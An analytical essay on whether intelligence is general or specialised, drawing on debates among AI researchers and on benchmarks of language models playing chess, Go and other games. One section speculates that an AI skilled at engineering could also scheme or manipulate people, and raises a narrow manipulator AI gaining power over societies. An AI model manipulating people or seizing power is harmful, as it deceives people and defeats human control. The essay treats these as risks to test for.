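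Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine an ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain. To the Greek, knowing about ships seems very different from knowing about anvils, and learning to fight with a spear does not teach a man to fight with a sword. A modern observer might notice that captains, smiths and soldiers all build long actions out of shorter ones and correct their movements as they go, and might connect these abilities with particular parts of the brain. Yudkowsky calls the example hugely oversimplified. He argues that differences between tasks are easy to see, but that seeing what they have in common requires a theory of how minds work. Since nobody has a complete theory, he thinks we should expect further discoveries to reveal more overlap, and should raise our estimate of that overlap now.

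The last step is weaker than the rest. Discoveries about minds can also reveal unexpected divisions between abilities. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after a brain injury but can still recognise most other objects. KataGo judges ordinary groups of stones very well but fails on groups that form rings, although the two problems seem much the same to human players. The comparison with chimpanzees also covers only tasks that people can learn, as Yudkowsky's own wording allows. It leaves out tasks that need quite different abilities, such as examining millions of chess positions in a minute. The evidence for a large overlap is therefore good within the range of human skills but much weaker outside it.

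### Armstrong's three abilities

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, observed in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (Armstrong, 2014) that AI researchers had thought in terms of general intelligence since the 1950s, but that their successes had come from narrow programs. Machines won at chess and the television quiz *Jeopardy!* without understanding, and cars drove themselves but could do little else. Armstrong concluded that people should lower their estimates of how formidable a general intelligence would be and of how well it would work to build one and let it specialise. He still thought that general intelligence was possible and deserved the most worry.

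He illustrated the possibility with three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100. Because a serious weakness in any of them would let a rival win, he defined a system's power as the product of the three scores. He assumed the first three designs below would take equal effort to build.

| Design | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
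| Partial specialist | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Social specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Social and spatial specialists joined | 21 | 21 | 5 | 2,205 |

The specialist wins, even though the formula favours balanced scores. The last row adds Armstrong's assumption that different kinds of intelligence combine badly, so joining two specialists produces something weaker than either. If they combined without loss, the scores would be 100, 100 and 5, and the power would be 50,000. The conclusion therefore depends on the model's assumption about how well specialists work together. The model does show that building a generalist could be a poor use of resources even when weakness in one area lowers overall power.

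Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI risk, objected that people specialise in hundreds of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, for which evolution never produced specialised minds. Wei Dai argued that this would be strange if building a general intelligence and letting it specialise were a poor method. Armstrong answered that a minimum of understanding and planning may achieve a lot, especially when each generation builds on the last, but that further increases in generality may not bring similar gains. Wei Dai replied that the returns to generality do not seem to diminish anywhere in the human range, even up to the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and that it would be odd if they started to diminish just above that level.

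Part of Armstrong's argument is now out of date. He relied on the lack of progress towards broad systems as well as the success of narrow ones, but the language model that found the attack on HAWK was far broader than anything in 2014. His point about chess and driving is still a reason to give less weight to the next prediction that a task needs understanding.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and AlphaGo Zero

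Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks of broad competence as a large collection of tools. When he debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, Yudkowsky thought that a small team with a better architecture might build an AI that improved itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Hanson expected most progress to come from many small innovations, spread across firms that share or sell their work. He later compared an AI able to do most jobs to a nation rather than a firm. One invention can transform a firm's product but makes much less difference to a nation, so nations grow more steadily.

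Neither Yudkowsky's theory nor Hanson's predicted AlphaGo specifically, and Yudkowsky lost money betting against the speed of its progress. But in October 2017, after DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, he argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program was evidence for his side. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published the piece. As he remembered the debate, Hanson had held that accumulated knowledge matters more than architecture, but AlphaGo Zero played better without the knowledge of Go that humans had built up over centuries. He added that a single laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple design, without needing components from an economy of specialist firms, and that Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to far beyond human level in two years, without any AI improving itself.

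Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another tool but saw no reason to think it was the last one needed, or close to the last. Architecture matters a great deal in a simple tool, but most practical software combines many tools in such complicated ways that managing the complexity becomes the main problem. Hanson expected the same of a system that could do most jobs, and he had estimated from past progress that such a system might take centuries to build.

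Yudkowsky's inference about knowledge holds for Go, where a program did not need human expertise, although Hanson's view might suggest that it would. But AlphaGo Zero replaced that expertise with 4.9 million practice games, which were easy to generate with an exact simulator. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply, writing that Hanson's side could still say that the real world contains many facts that are slow to learn, but that relying on this would be dangerous because people quickly learn such facts from one another.

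The inference about one laboratory pulling ahead is weaker. In May 2018, seven months after DeepMind published its method, Facebook released its own version, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against leading professionals. This fits Hanson's view that innovations spread, but it doesn't show how long a laboratory could stay ahead if it kept its method secret.

The result does not strongly support either Yudkowsky's or Hanson's view of general AI. Yudkowsky himself said that AlphaGo was clearly not general. Two months later, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, which made the tool look more versatile, but each game still needed its own player. One reader of the exchange suggested that the evidence would favour Yudkowsky more clearly if the human brain turned out to be simple and uniform, or if AI systems kept gaining abilities for years without becoming more complicated.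 Hanson agreed that these were the most relevant kinds of evidence.

Another comment compared Hanson's view to a carpenter's toolbox, where each tool does one small job that comes up in making wardrobes, tables and much else. Many tasks can therefore share subproblems even if no single mechanism solves them all. Hanson could accept much of what Yudkowsky believes about the overlap between tasks and still expect no sudden leap, because someone has to make all the tools and fit them together.

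### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI could come to do everything people can do, and do it better, without being a single general agent. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, including developing new services. If no existing service can handle a request, it goes to a service that trains a new system for it. Harder requests go to a broader, slower research service.

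His main example is engineering design. In outline, a design service would work like this:

1. A conversational system finds out what the client wants.
2. A second system turns the informal description into exact specifications.
3. Others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score the results.
4. A shared library stores useful designs for later projects.
5. People discuss the proposals and decide what to build.

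Human engineers already divide the work in roughly this way. As Drexler points out, a general agent that designed aircraft would also have to do all of these steps. Putting them inside one opaque system does not make them simpler, while dividing them lets people inspect, test and replace each part. Developers who select systems for speed and quality at a bounded task also discourage any activity that does not contribute to it.

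Drexler accepts that a service may benefit from broad knowledge. A translation system might work better if it knew psychology, history and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. He says the whole collection of services would itself be a general artificial intelligence. His account differs from the usual one mainly in terminology, in being more concrete, and in not assuming a single agent. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore mostly about the best way to organise broad competence.

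Drexler's expectation of many separately developed specialists has not held up well. Four years later, he acknowledged that language models use one general technology to provide distinct services, such as translation and summarising. In the toy calculation's terms, the shared part was large enough to be worth learning once. A company can still give such a model a bounded role within a larger system, so his proposal about organisation still applies. But Drexler says more research is needed on when a collection of services would avoid behaving like an agent.

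### What LeCun and Hassabis disagree about

Yann LeCun, a former head of AI research at Meta who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long disliked the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the blog Language Log, transcribes a 2025 talk in Paris in which he called the term a misnomer because "human intelligence is actually quite specialized". In December 2025 he said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that people only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are terrible at because they do not have enough memory to search a large tree of moves.

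Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis agreed any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains, and the large models behind today's AI, are approximately Turing machines, so in theory they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He was less struck by how badly people play chess than by their having invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

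LeCun and three other researchers replied in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots.

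Being approximately a Turing machine is weak evidence that a system is generally intelligent. An old home computer is approximately one too, but nobody calls it generally intelligent, because someone has to write every program it runs. We can also infer little about what a system can learn in a year from what it could learn with unlimited time. Failing at most possible problems is likewise weak evidence against a person's generality, because nearly all of those problems are patternless. The interesting range of generality lies between solving everything computable and doing only the few things that one specialist can do.

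| Question | Goldfeder and colleagues | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| Can a finite mind do well at every computable task? | No | No |
| Does human breadth deserve the word "general"? | No | Yes |
| Could a brain learn anything, given unlimited time and data? | Doubtful, and beside the point | Yes, approximately |
| Are today's models enough for human-level AI? | No, and the field relies on them too much | Probably not; one or two more breakthroughs may be needed |

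The second row is about the term AGI, which Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. It would have general intelligence in the sense used throughout this discussion, and more of it than any person has. They reject the label AGI because the system would still be unable to do most conceivable tasks.

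The last row is about facts, on which the two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that in January Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's. The Decoder reports that later in the dispute he thought it possible within five years. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead DeepMind's Gemini models, said reasoning keeps becoming more general but the models still cannot learn from experience. LeCun had called predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional. He favours systems that learn a model of how the world works, while Hassabis expects fewer changes.

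Goldfeder and colleagues also make a factual claim that bears on Yudkowsky's second question. They expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to do worse at each than a specialist with the same resources. Training a network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, which researchers call negative transfer. As Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, it can also make the network better when the tasks share structure. So the answer depends on how much the particular tasks overlap, which general arguments about finite resources cannot settle. Goldfeder's team also allows that a broad system might match the specialists by sending each problem to specialised internal parts, though from the outside it would still be one system with both skills.

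### Strange combinations of ability

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, published the same month, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also criticize the usual idea of general intelligence. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But they see no neutral way to weight the many possible goals and environments, so they think any single score for general intelligence depends on an arbitrary choice of weights.

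Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence familiar and AI strange, because AI combines superhuman results with mistakes that few people would make. The Go program KataGo fits this description, since it plays at a superhuman level but can misjudge rings of stones, though the paper mainly discusses programs that recognise images. A change to a picture that is too small for people to see can make such a program misidentify the object. Critics have taken this as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. Likewise, they argue, a high score on an IQ test does not show that an AI has the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people.

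Unlike LeCun, they keep the word "general" and treat it as a matter of degree. They accept that chess programs such as Deep Blue are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, so some comparisons are meaningful even without an exact scale. Ranking a person and a language model by breadth may not be as easy. Whether their warning against inferring one ability from another holds depends on how closely abilities go together in AI systems, which has to be tested by experiment.

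### Predicting the shapes of proteins

Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as their main example of successful specialisation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Working out one structure in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods on structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. In the 2020 test, the second version of AlphaFold had a median score of about 92 out of 100, where around 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory result. AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins, though it predicts only the final shape, not the process of folding.

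The system starts from the protein's sequence and looks up similar sequences in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. A neural network trained on about 170,000 known structures combines such clues to work out which parts of the chain are near each other, then produces coordinates for the atoms.

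AlphaFold predicts protein structures but cannot hold a conversation or play Go. It shows that a task of great scientific value can be done without general AI, as AlphaGo showed for a game. Predicting protein structures also resembles Go in some of the ways that help a narrow program, since the input and output have an exact form and researchers can measure a prediction's accuracy against laboratory results. Biologists decide which proteins are worth studying and what to do with the predictions, which is a much less well-defined job.

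AlphaFold is weaker evidence that specialists beat generalists. In 2020 it competed only against other specialised methods, so its victory could not show how much its narrowness helped. Its own methods were also only partly specialised. The network relies heavily on attention, a technique for relating distant parts of the input to one another, which researchers had developed for translating languages. Translating a sentence and predicting how a protein folds both involve finding out which distant elements affect each other, which is the kind of hidden similarity that Yudkowsky expects.

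Hanson can also point to AlphaFold. Its builders combined the borrowed technique with parts designed around the geometry of proteins. When they removed components one at a time, they found that many of them contributed to AlphaFold's accuracy, so the borrowed technique accounted for much of that accuracy but not all of it.

### What chess teaches people

Parents and schools often hope that chess will make children better at other things. In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, psychologists who study expertise, combined the results of 24 studies and found that children who had taken chess lessons did better at mathematics, reading and other mental tests. The average advantage was about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. But almost none of the studies compared chess with another new and enjoyable activity, so the gain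 might have come from the attention and excitement.

Sala and Gobet then ran a better-controlled experiment with 233 primary-school children. One group had 25 hours of chess lessons, another learned draughts, and a third had ordinary lessons. Afterwards, the groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem-solving. A smaller experiment, with Go in place of draughts, gave a similar result. In England, a trial in 100 schools found no effect of chess lessons on mathematics a year later. On average, chess players do score higher than other people on tests of mental ability, but that could be because able people are more likely to take up chess and keep playing.

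Experiments on memory help explain why so little skill carries over from one task to another. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds. A master could replace about 16 pieces from memory and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Years of practice had taught the master to recognise thousands of arrangements that occur in chess, but had not improved the master's memory in general. In a later experiment, a student practised until he could repeat 79 digits from memory, but he could still remember only about six letters.

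This evidence counts against the idea that becoming excellent at one task makes a person much better at distant ones. It does not refute Yudkowsky's claim, which is about the capacity to learn. People may have a broad ability to learn and still acquire narrow skills with it. The student who memorised digits and the child who learns chess both use a brain that can learn languages, cooking and algebra, even if practising one skill doesn't improve the others.

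Machines need not follow the human pattern in either respect. AlphaZero used separate networks for chess and Go, so training one could not improve the other. When a single network learns many tasks, training on one changes the numbers it uses for the others, which may improve or worsen its performance on them.

### An engineer that cannot manipulate people

People who want to make AI safe have a practical reason to care how far apart different abilities are. They would like help from an AI that is excellent at engineering, for example, but has little skill at deceiving or manipulating anyone. Yudkowsky lists this hope among the positions that people seriously hold. He also lists the hope that a system that only makes predictions, or only draws up plans for people to carry out, would not be a small step away from a dangerous agent. Each hope depends on two abilities being reasonably far apart.

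*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that an AI can't be a genius engineer without also being a genius schemer. It likens an AI that can design new technology but can't plot to one that can drive cars of only one colour. It reasons that the world has many levels, each with its own rules. For example, a ball does not behave like the particles it consists of, and the rules of a story have little to do with those of grammar. On this view, a mind that can make discoveries has to be able to model whatever it finds at the next level, so it can model people too. The essay treats this ability as all or nothing, like being a Turing machine.

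The comparison with Turing machines is a poor guide to skill. Two computers may both be able to run any program even if one of them has no useful programs. The essay also claims that language models lack general intelligence, and predicts that AI systems without it will be useless for automating research. Yet a language model found the attack on HAWK that two rounds of expert review had missed. Either such models already have general intelligence in the essay's sense, or some original research doesn't require it.

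The more moderate worry is harder to dismiss, because a system that can learn engineering from books and conversations could probably learn psychology from them too. AlphaFold would never learn to flatter anyone, because it can learn only about molecules. But even the design service that Drexler proposes would need to understand what its clients want and predict what they would approve of. He offers such predictions as a way to keep AI under control, but a manipulator could use the same knowledge. Drexler answers that the service's task would limit how it used what it knew, which is a claim about the system's aims and organisation rather than its abilities.

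A specialized AI could still be dangerous even if tasks had little in common. Commenting on Armstrong's model, Wei Dai described the specialist with scores of 100, 5 and 5 as a machine that could gain power over human societies without knowing what to do with it. If such a narrow manipulator is easier to build than a general intelligence, it may come first. A person could make up for some of its weaknesses by supplying scientific and practical judgement.

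Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument therefore implies that developers have to test for manipulation separately, whatever a system can do in engineering. A single test shows only what the system can do at that moment. To find out how far apart the two skills are, developers also need to measure how much additional training or information a system competent at engineering needs to become competent at manipulation.

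## What general-purpose language models do at games

If different tasks have a lot in common, a system with broad abilities should play chess well even if nobody built it for chess. Language models have such broad abilities. They learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and developers then train them to follow instructions and work through problems step by step. The same model can draft a contract, fix a program and explain a chess opening, and anyone can test its chess by describing a position and asking for a move.

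### Chess without an engine

Early results were very poor. On the 2024 leaderboard *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, no language model won a game against a program that picks its moves at random. Most of their draws came from reaching the 200-move limit.

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) extended this test to more than 50 models. Each move starts a new conversation with no record of the earlier moves. The model can ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or it can make a move. It loses the game if it gives three invalid replies in a row or goes ten exchanges without moving.

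In the main comparison, 44 models each played 30 games as Black against the random player. Models trained to reason before answering won 45.4% of their games on average, while the others won 0.7%. Breaking the rules of the test, for example by repeatedly trying illegal moves, ended 24.4% of games for the reasoning models and 71.9% for the others. Only OpenAI's o3, at its medium reasoning setting, won all 30 games.

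Some models scored considerably higher at chess when they were given a list of legal moves, which a child who has just learned the rules doesn't need. If a draw counts as half a win, Grok 3 Mini scored 63% with the list and 37% without it, and o4-mini scored 95% with it and 87% without it.

The better models then played Komodo Dragon, a chess program with adjustable strength. o3, at its low reasoning setting, earned a rating of 758 on Chess.com's scale, where the average user has 611 and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen has 2839. It scored 72% against a Komodo setting rated 750 but only 3% against one rated 1375. A player rated 758 should score about half against the 750 setting, so o3 must have dropped more points than expected against the weakest settings. Technical failures such as timeouts counted in these games, which may partly explain this.

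In August 2025, Google launched Game Arena, a public platform where AI models play each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced a ranking based on more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. o3 won the opening exhibition among eight models. Chessdom reports that they played from text alone, without tools or any check that their moves were legal. By February 2026, Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were the leaders, according to Kelly (2026) in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*.

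Models released since then play much better. These figures come from chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which estimates ratings on the scale used by the chess website Lichess. The words in brackets are reasoning settings, and the last column gives the share of moves legal on the first attempt.

| Model | Released | Games | Rating | 95% range | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
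| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Nov 2026 | 13 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Sep 2026 | 61 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | Nov 2026 | 11 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Sep 2023 | 118 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | Jul 2026 | 23 | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 98.7% |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 204 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 86.9% |

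The best of these models would beat most people who play chess online, but they still sometimes try illegal moves. If 98.2% of a model's moves are legal and its errors are independent, it has about an even chance of getting through a 40-move game without an illegal move. Under chessbenchllm's rules, a model that tries an illegal move gets one more try and forfeits if that is also illegal. GPT-4 ranks below a program that moves at random, presumably because it forfeited so often.

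Skill at chess has not simply followed general ability. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model from 2023, has a slightly higher chess rating than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it is far weaker at almost everything else. It is an older kind of model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. The test includes the list of moves so far, so the model can probably continue the game as it would any familiar kind of document. This would be a narrow skill learned from game records, in a system that has many other skills.

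### Why the ratings don't match

The same random player has a rating of 400 on chessbenchllm's scale and −122 on Kolasani's. Both ratings can be correct because a chess rating predicts how players in one pool will score against each other, and whoever sets up the pool decides where the scale starts. The LLM Chess leaderboard therefore warns against comparing ratings from different pools, even those of human players.

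Two recent models show how large the differences can be. The first row of the table comes from *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), and the last comes from a leaderboard summarised in *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026).

| Source | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues | 2201 | 2071 |
| chessbenchllm | 2178 | 1587 |
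| Doroshenko | 1869 | – |

Even the gap between the models differs between the first two sources, at 130 points in one and 591 in the other, although both used the high reasoning setting. The number of games is small, and the models received the position in different forms. Kolasani and colleagues found that o4-mini's score against the random player rose from 73% to 95% when they described the board in the standard one-line notation instead of drawing it with chess symbols.

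The highest ratings may also be inflated. To measure the strongest language models, chessbenchllm's maintainers use Eubos, an ordinary chess program that searches for its moves and has a fixed rating of 2357 on their scale. Eubos should score about 89% against opponents rated 2000, but it scored over 99% in 64 games, winning 63 and drawing one. If most of those games were against the top models, their ratings are too high. The maintainers also expect the models to do worse against people, who are better than programs at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness.

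### The distance to Stockfish

Ratings are safer to compare when they come from the same set of games. Bhaskar and colleagues had every model play four games against each of eight chess programs of known strength, including Stockfish with strict limits on how many positions it could examine per move.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions per move | 2838 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 positions per move | 2597 |
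| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions per move | 2085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Stockfish, 10 positions per move | 1978 |

Stockfish normally examines millions of positions per second, so 3,000 positions take it a few thousandths of a second at most. Even with that limit, it should score about 99% of the points against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single game with GPT-5.6 Sol at the high setting often cost more than $15. Gemini 4 and GPT-6 are newer than the models in this comparison, but their ratings don't suggest that they have come close to full-strength Stockfish.

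In the same study, Bhaskar and colleagues tested language models on 1,000 positions from human games, counting a move as a mistake if it reduced the player's expected score by at least ten percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a mistake in 11% of the positions, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 13%. At that rate a model makes four or five mistakes in a 40-move game. A strong program will exploit all of them, though an amateur may miss some.

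*Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, tested models on chess positions they could not have memorised. A program played the first six moves of each game at random, continued with the chess engine Stockfish at varying strength, and picked out 100 positions with a single best move. When the test came out in December 2025, every leading model found the best move in fewer than 40% of them. Five people each tried a sample of 20. The best two each got 75% and the worst got 40%, though the sampled puzzles were few and slightly harder than the full set.

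General models have learned to play chess respectably without being built for it, which supports the view that different tasks have a lot in common. But they have not mastered the game, and programs that can only play chess, such as Stockfish, are still far better. Kelly says the models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" rather than calculation. Whether or not that is right, a model that writes out its reasoning in words can consider only a tiny fraction of the positions that Stockfish checks in the same time.

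### Tic-tac-toe, Go and altered rules

A language model can recite the strategy for tic-tac-toe, or write a minimax program that plays it perfectly, but may still lose when it plays the game itself move by move. GameTheAI's *February 2026 Leaderboard* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a tic-tac-toe rating of 1404 and the fifth-placed entry, GLM-4.7, a rating of 1199. If every model played perfectly, every game would be a draw and all the ratings would be equal. The 205-point gap means that Claude should score about 76% against GLM-4.7, so some models were evidently still losing games that Michie's matchboxes had learned to draw in 1961.

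Go is harder for language models than chess, probably because people have written much less about it in a form that models can learn from. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models by giving them the moves of a game so far and asking for the next one. An answer counted as correct if KataGo, a superhuman Go program, included it in its list of up to ten candidate moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general models tested, chose a correct move in 34.3% of 1,000 positions, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 17.6%. A small network trained to imitate human beginners did so in 67.4%. The general models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

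Small changes to a game's rules can show whether a model has learned to reason about the game or has only learned common patterns. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether short sequences of opening moves were legal, first in ordinary chess and then in a version where the knights and bishops swap starting squares. GPT-4 was much less accurate on the altered game, although the pieces move as before and a person who knows chess adjusts quickly. GPT-4 is an old model that did not reason at length before answering, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it is a reason not to infer a general understanding of chess from good play in familiar positions.

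### Teaching a language model to play

A general system might acquire a narrow skill by learning from a specialist. Ma and colleagues did this for Go with LoGos, a language model trained in two stages. They took ten million positions from more than five million games by strong players and had KataGo, a specialist Go program, list the best moves in each position, with likely continuations and chances of winning. They turned these lists into short written analyses and mixed them with worked problems in mathematics and programming, so that the model would learn Go without losing its other skills.

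In the second stage, LoGos wrote out its own reasoning about a position before choosing a move. It received the highest reward for choosing KataGo's first choice, smaller rewards for lower-ranked moves, and a deduction for misjudging the chance of winning. The model began to reason about Go positions in the style it had learned from mathematics.

The smaller version of LoGos found one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.1% of the test positions. The table compares its other skills with those of two models of the same family and size, one with ordinary training in following instructions and one that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

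| Test | LoGos | Instruction model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go moves | 88.1% | 8.0% | 0.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 37.9% | 39.9% | 41.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 40.0% | 3.3% | 33.3% |
| Programming | 23.4% | 16.2% | 20.4% |

LoGos became slightly worse at science and better at mathematics and programming. This shows that a model, at least one of this size, can add an expert skill while keeping its general abilities. The improvement in mathematics may not come from learning Go, since LoGos also trained on a great deal of mathematics.

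Ma and colleagues describe LoGos as comparable to human professionals. The 88.1% score is not strong evidence for that, because imitating a beginner is enough to score 67.4%. They also rely on full games against other programs. Even a professional-level player would be much weaker than KataGo, which was used to train LoGos and can only play Go.

Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen, a model that plays chess and explains its moves. They put part of a chess program inside a language model instead of having the language model imitate such a program. A network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero processes the board, and new connections carry its internal numbers into a small general language model, which writes an explanation and names a move.

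To teach the language model what Leela's numbers meant, Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the connections on simple questions whose answers a program could check, such as which pieces stand on a certain file, then on harder ones about captures and checks up to eight moves ahead. They used several thousand examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol to teach the model the form of a good explanation. After this training, the model had a rating of 1782.

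They then repeated the following procedure seven times:

1. Queen analyses a position and suggests three promising moves.
2. It analyses the position after each of those moves.
3. If one of these analyses recommends a mistake, by Stockfish's judgement, the procedure starts again from that later position.
4. Another language model combines the three analyses into a single explanation of the original position.
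5. Queen trains on the combined explanations, except where the new line of play is worse than its original one.

This resembles AlphaZero's training, except that the search produces explanations in words. Queen's rating rose to 2697, far above those of the general models in the same study and just below the 2730 of a typical grandmaster in fast games on Lichess.

Much of that strength comes from the chess network. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports that Leela's network is rated 2987 on its own, 290 points higher than Queen, so putting the network's knowledge into words makes it play worse.

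The headline's figure of 514 is misleading. Bhaskar and colleagues got it by training a separate version without the chess network, not by removing the network from the finished Queen. They gave this version the board as a list of pieces and trained it only to the early stage at which the normal model had reached 1782. It lost all 32 games, and any model that did so would have been rated 514. The chess network didn't help a language model that hadn't been trained to read it. A version that kept the network but skipped the training questions also lost every game, and it chose an acceptable first move in 1.3% of puzzles, compared with 9.7% for the version without the network.

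Fluent explanations were a poor sign of good chess play. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade several models' explanations out of five. A small language model from earlier research, which had lost all its games, scored 4.94 for fluency, while Queen scored 4.45. For using chess concepts correctly, Queen scored only 2.76, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself 3.61. A model that grades its own work is not an ideal judge, but Queen's low score fits the researchers' report that it sometimes describes tactics that are not on the board.

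LoGos and Queen got their skill from specialists that had already learned the game. They show that a broad system can acquire narrow expertise, but not that its breadth alone would have been enough.

### General systems that write specialised ones

A person who wants the best move in a chess position opens Stockfish rather than thinking harder. A language model with access to a computer could do the same, or could write a chess program and let it play. Carlini's language models, for example, adapted Stockfish to run on a 1995 desktop, and the resulting program played chess far better than any of the models that wrote it. But they started from the best chess program in the world, so this doesn't show how well they can do without an existing program to adapt.

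Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to evolve game-playing programs. The model proposes a change to an existing program, a computer plays the new version against others, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. They separated the search code, which has to work for every game, from code that holds knowledge about a single game, such as a formula for judging positions. The model writes the game-specific code from the rules.

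This separation lets researchers tell which part is responsible for a win. A mediocre search with an excellent formula can beat a good search with a bad formula. Li and colleagues therefore gave each new search procedure the same knowledge of the game as a standard one, AlphaZero's, which has a bonus for neglected moves, and tested the two against each other.

One of the resulting programs changes the constant c in that bonus according to the situation. It multiplies c by 1 + 0.05 × ln A, where A is the number of legal moves, so it explores more widely when there are more choices. The factor is about 1.18 with 35 moves, as in a typical chess position, and about 1.29 with 361, as at the start of a game of Go. The program increases c by another quarter if the game has hidden information. These are small adjustments to a known method, but the language model found them, and the same code runs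 unchanged on every game.

With 50 milliseconds per move, the new search procedures ranked above AlphaZero's in 65% of the 50 games used to develop them, 62% of 19 games they had not encountered, and 70% of 360 computer-generated games. The computer-generated games reduce the worry that the language model had read about the games beforehand. When trained neural networks evaluated the positions, the new procedures ranked higher in 53% of games, with too much uncertainty to call either method better.

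They fared badly against programs built by experts for one game. These are the scores against the weakest settings of such programs.

| Game | Score of the evolved programs |
|---|---|
| Othello | 32–41% |
| Go (9 × 9) | at most 10% |
| Chess | at most 7% |

At medium and high settings, the expert programs won nearly every game. Li and colleagues conclude that better search improves whatever knowledge a program has but cannot make up for missing knowledge. Stockfish and KataGo evaluate positions with networks trained on a huge number of examples, while the language model wrote its formulas from the rules. AlphaGo had a similar advantage over earlier Go programs.

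The experiment is the closest example so far of a general intelligence developing its own specialised algorithms, a possibility Yudkowsky raises in his essay. It produced useful improvements and a wide range of competent players, but no champion. Gemini 3.5 Flash is a fast, inexpensive model, so a stronger one might do better, especially if it could also train neural networks for each game.

### From games to mathematics

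Sala and Gobet found little sign that chess lessons make children better at mathematics. This kind of transfer is easier to test in a language model, because researchers can copy the model, train one copy on a game and compare the two. Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues did this in *SPIRAL* (2025), using self-play at tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting.

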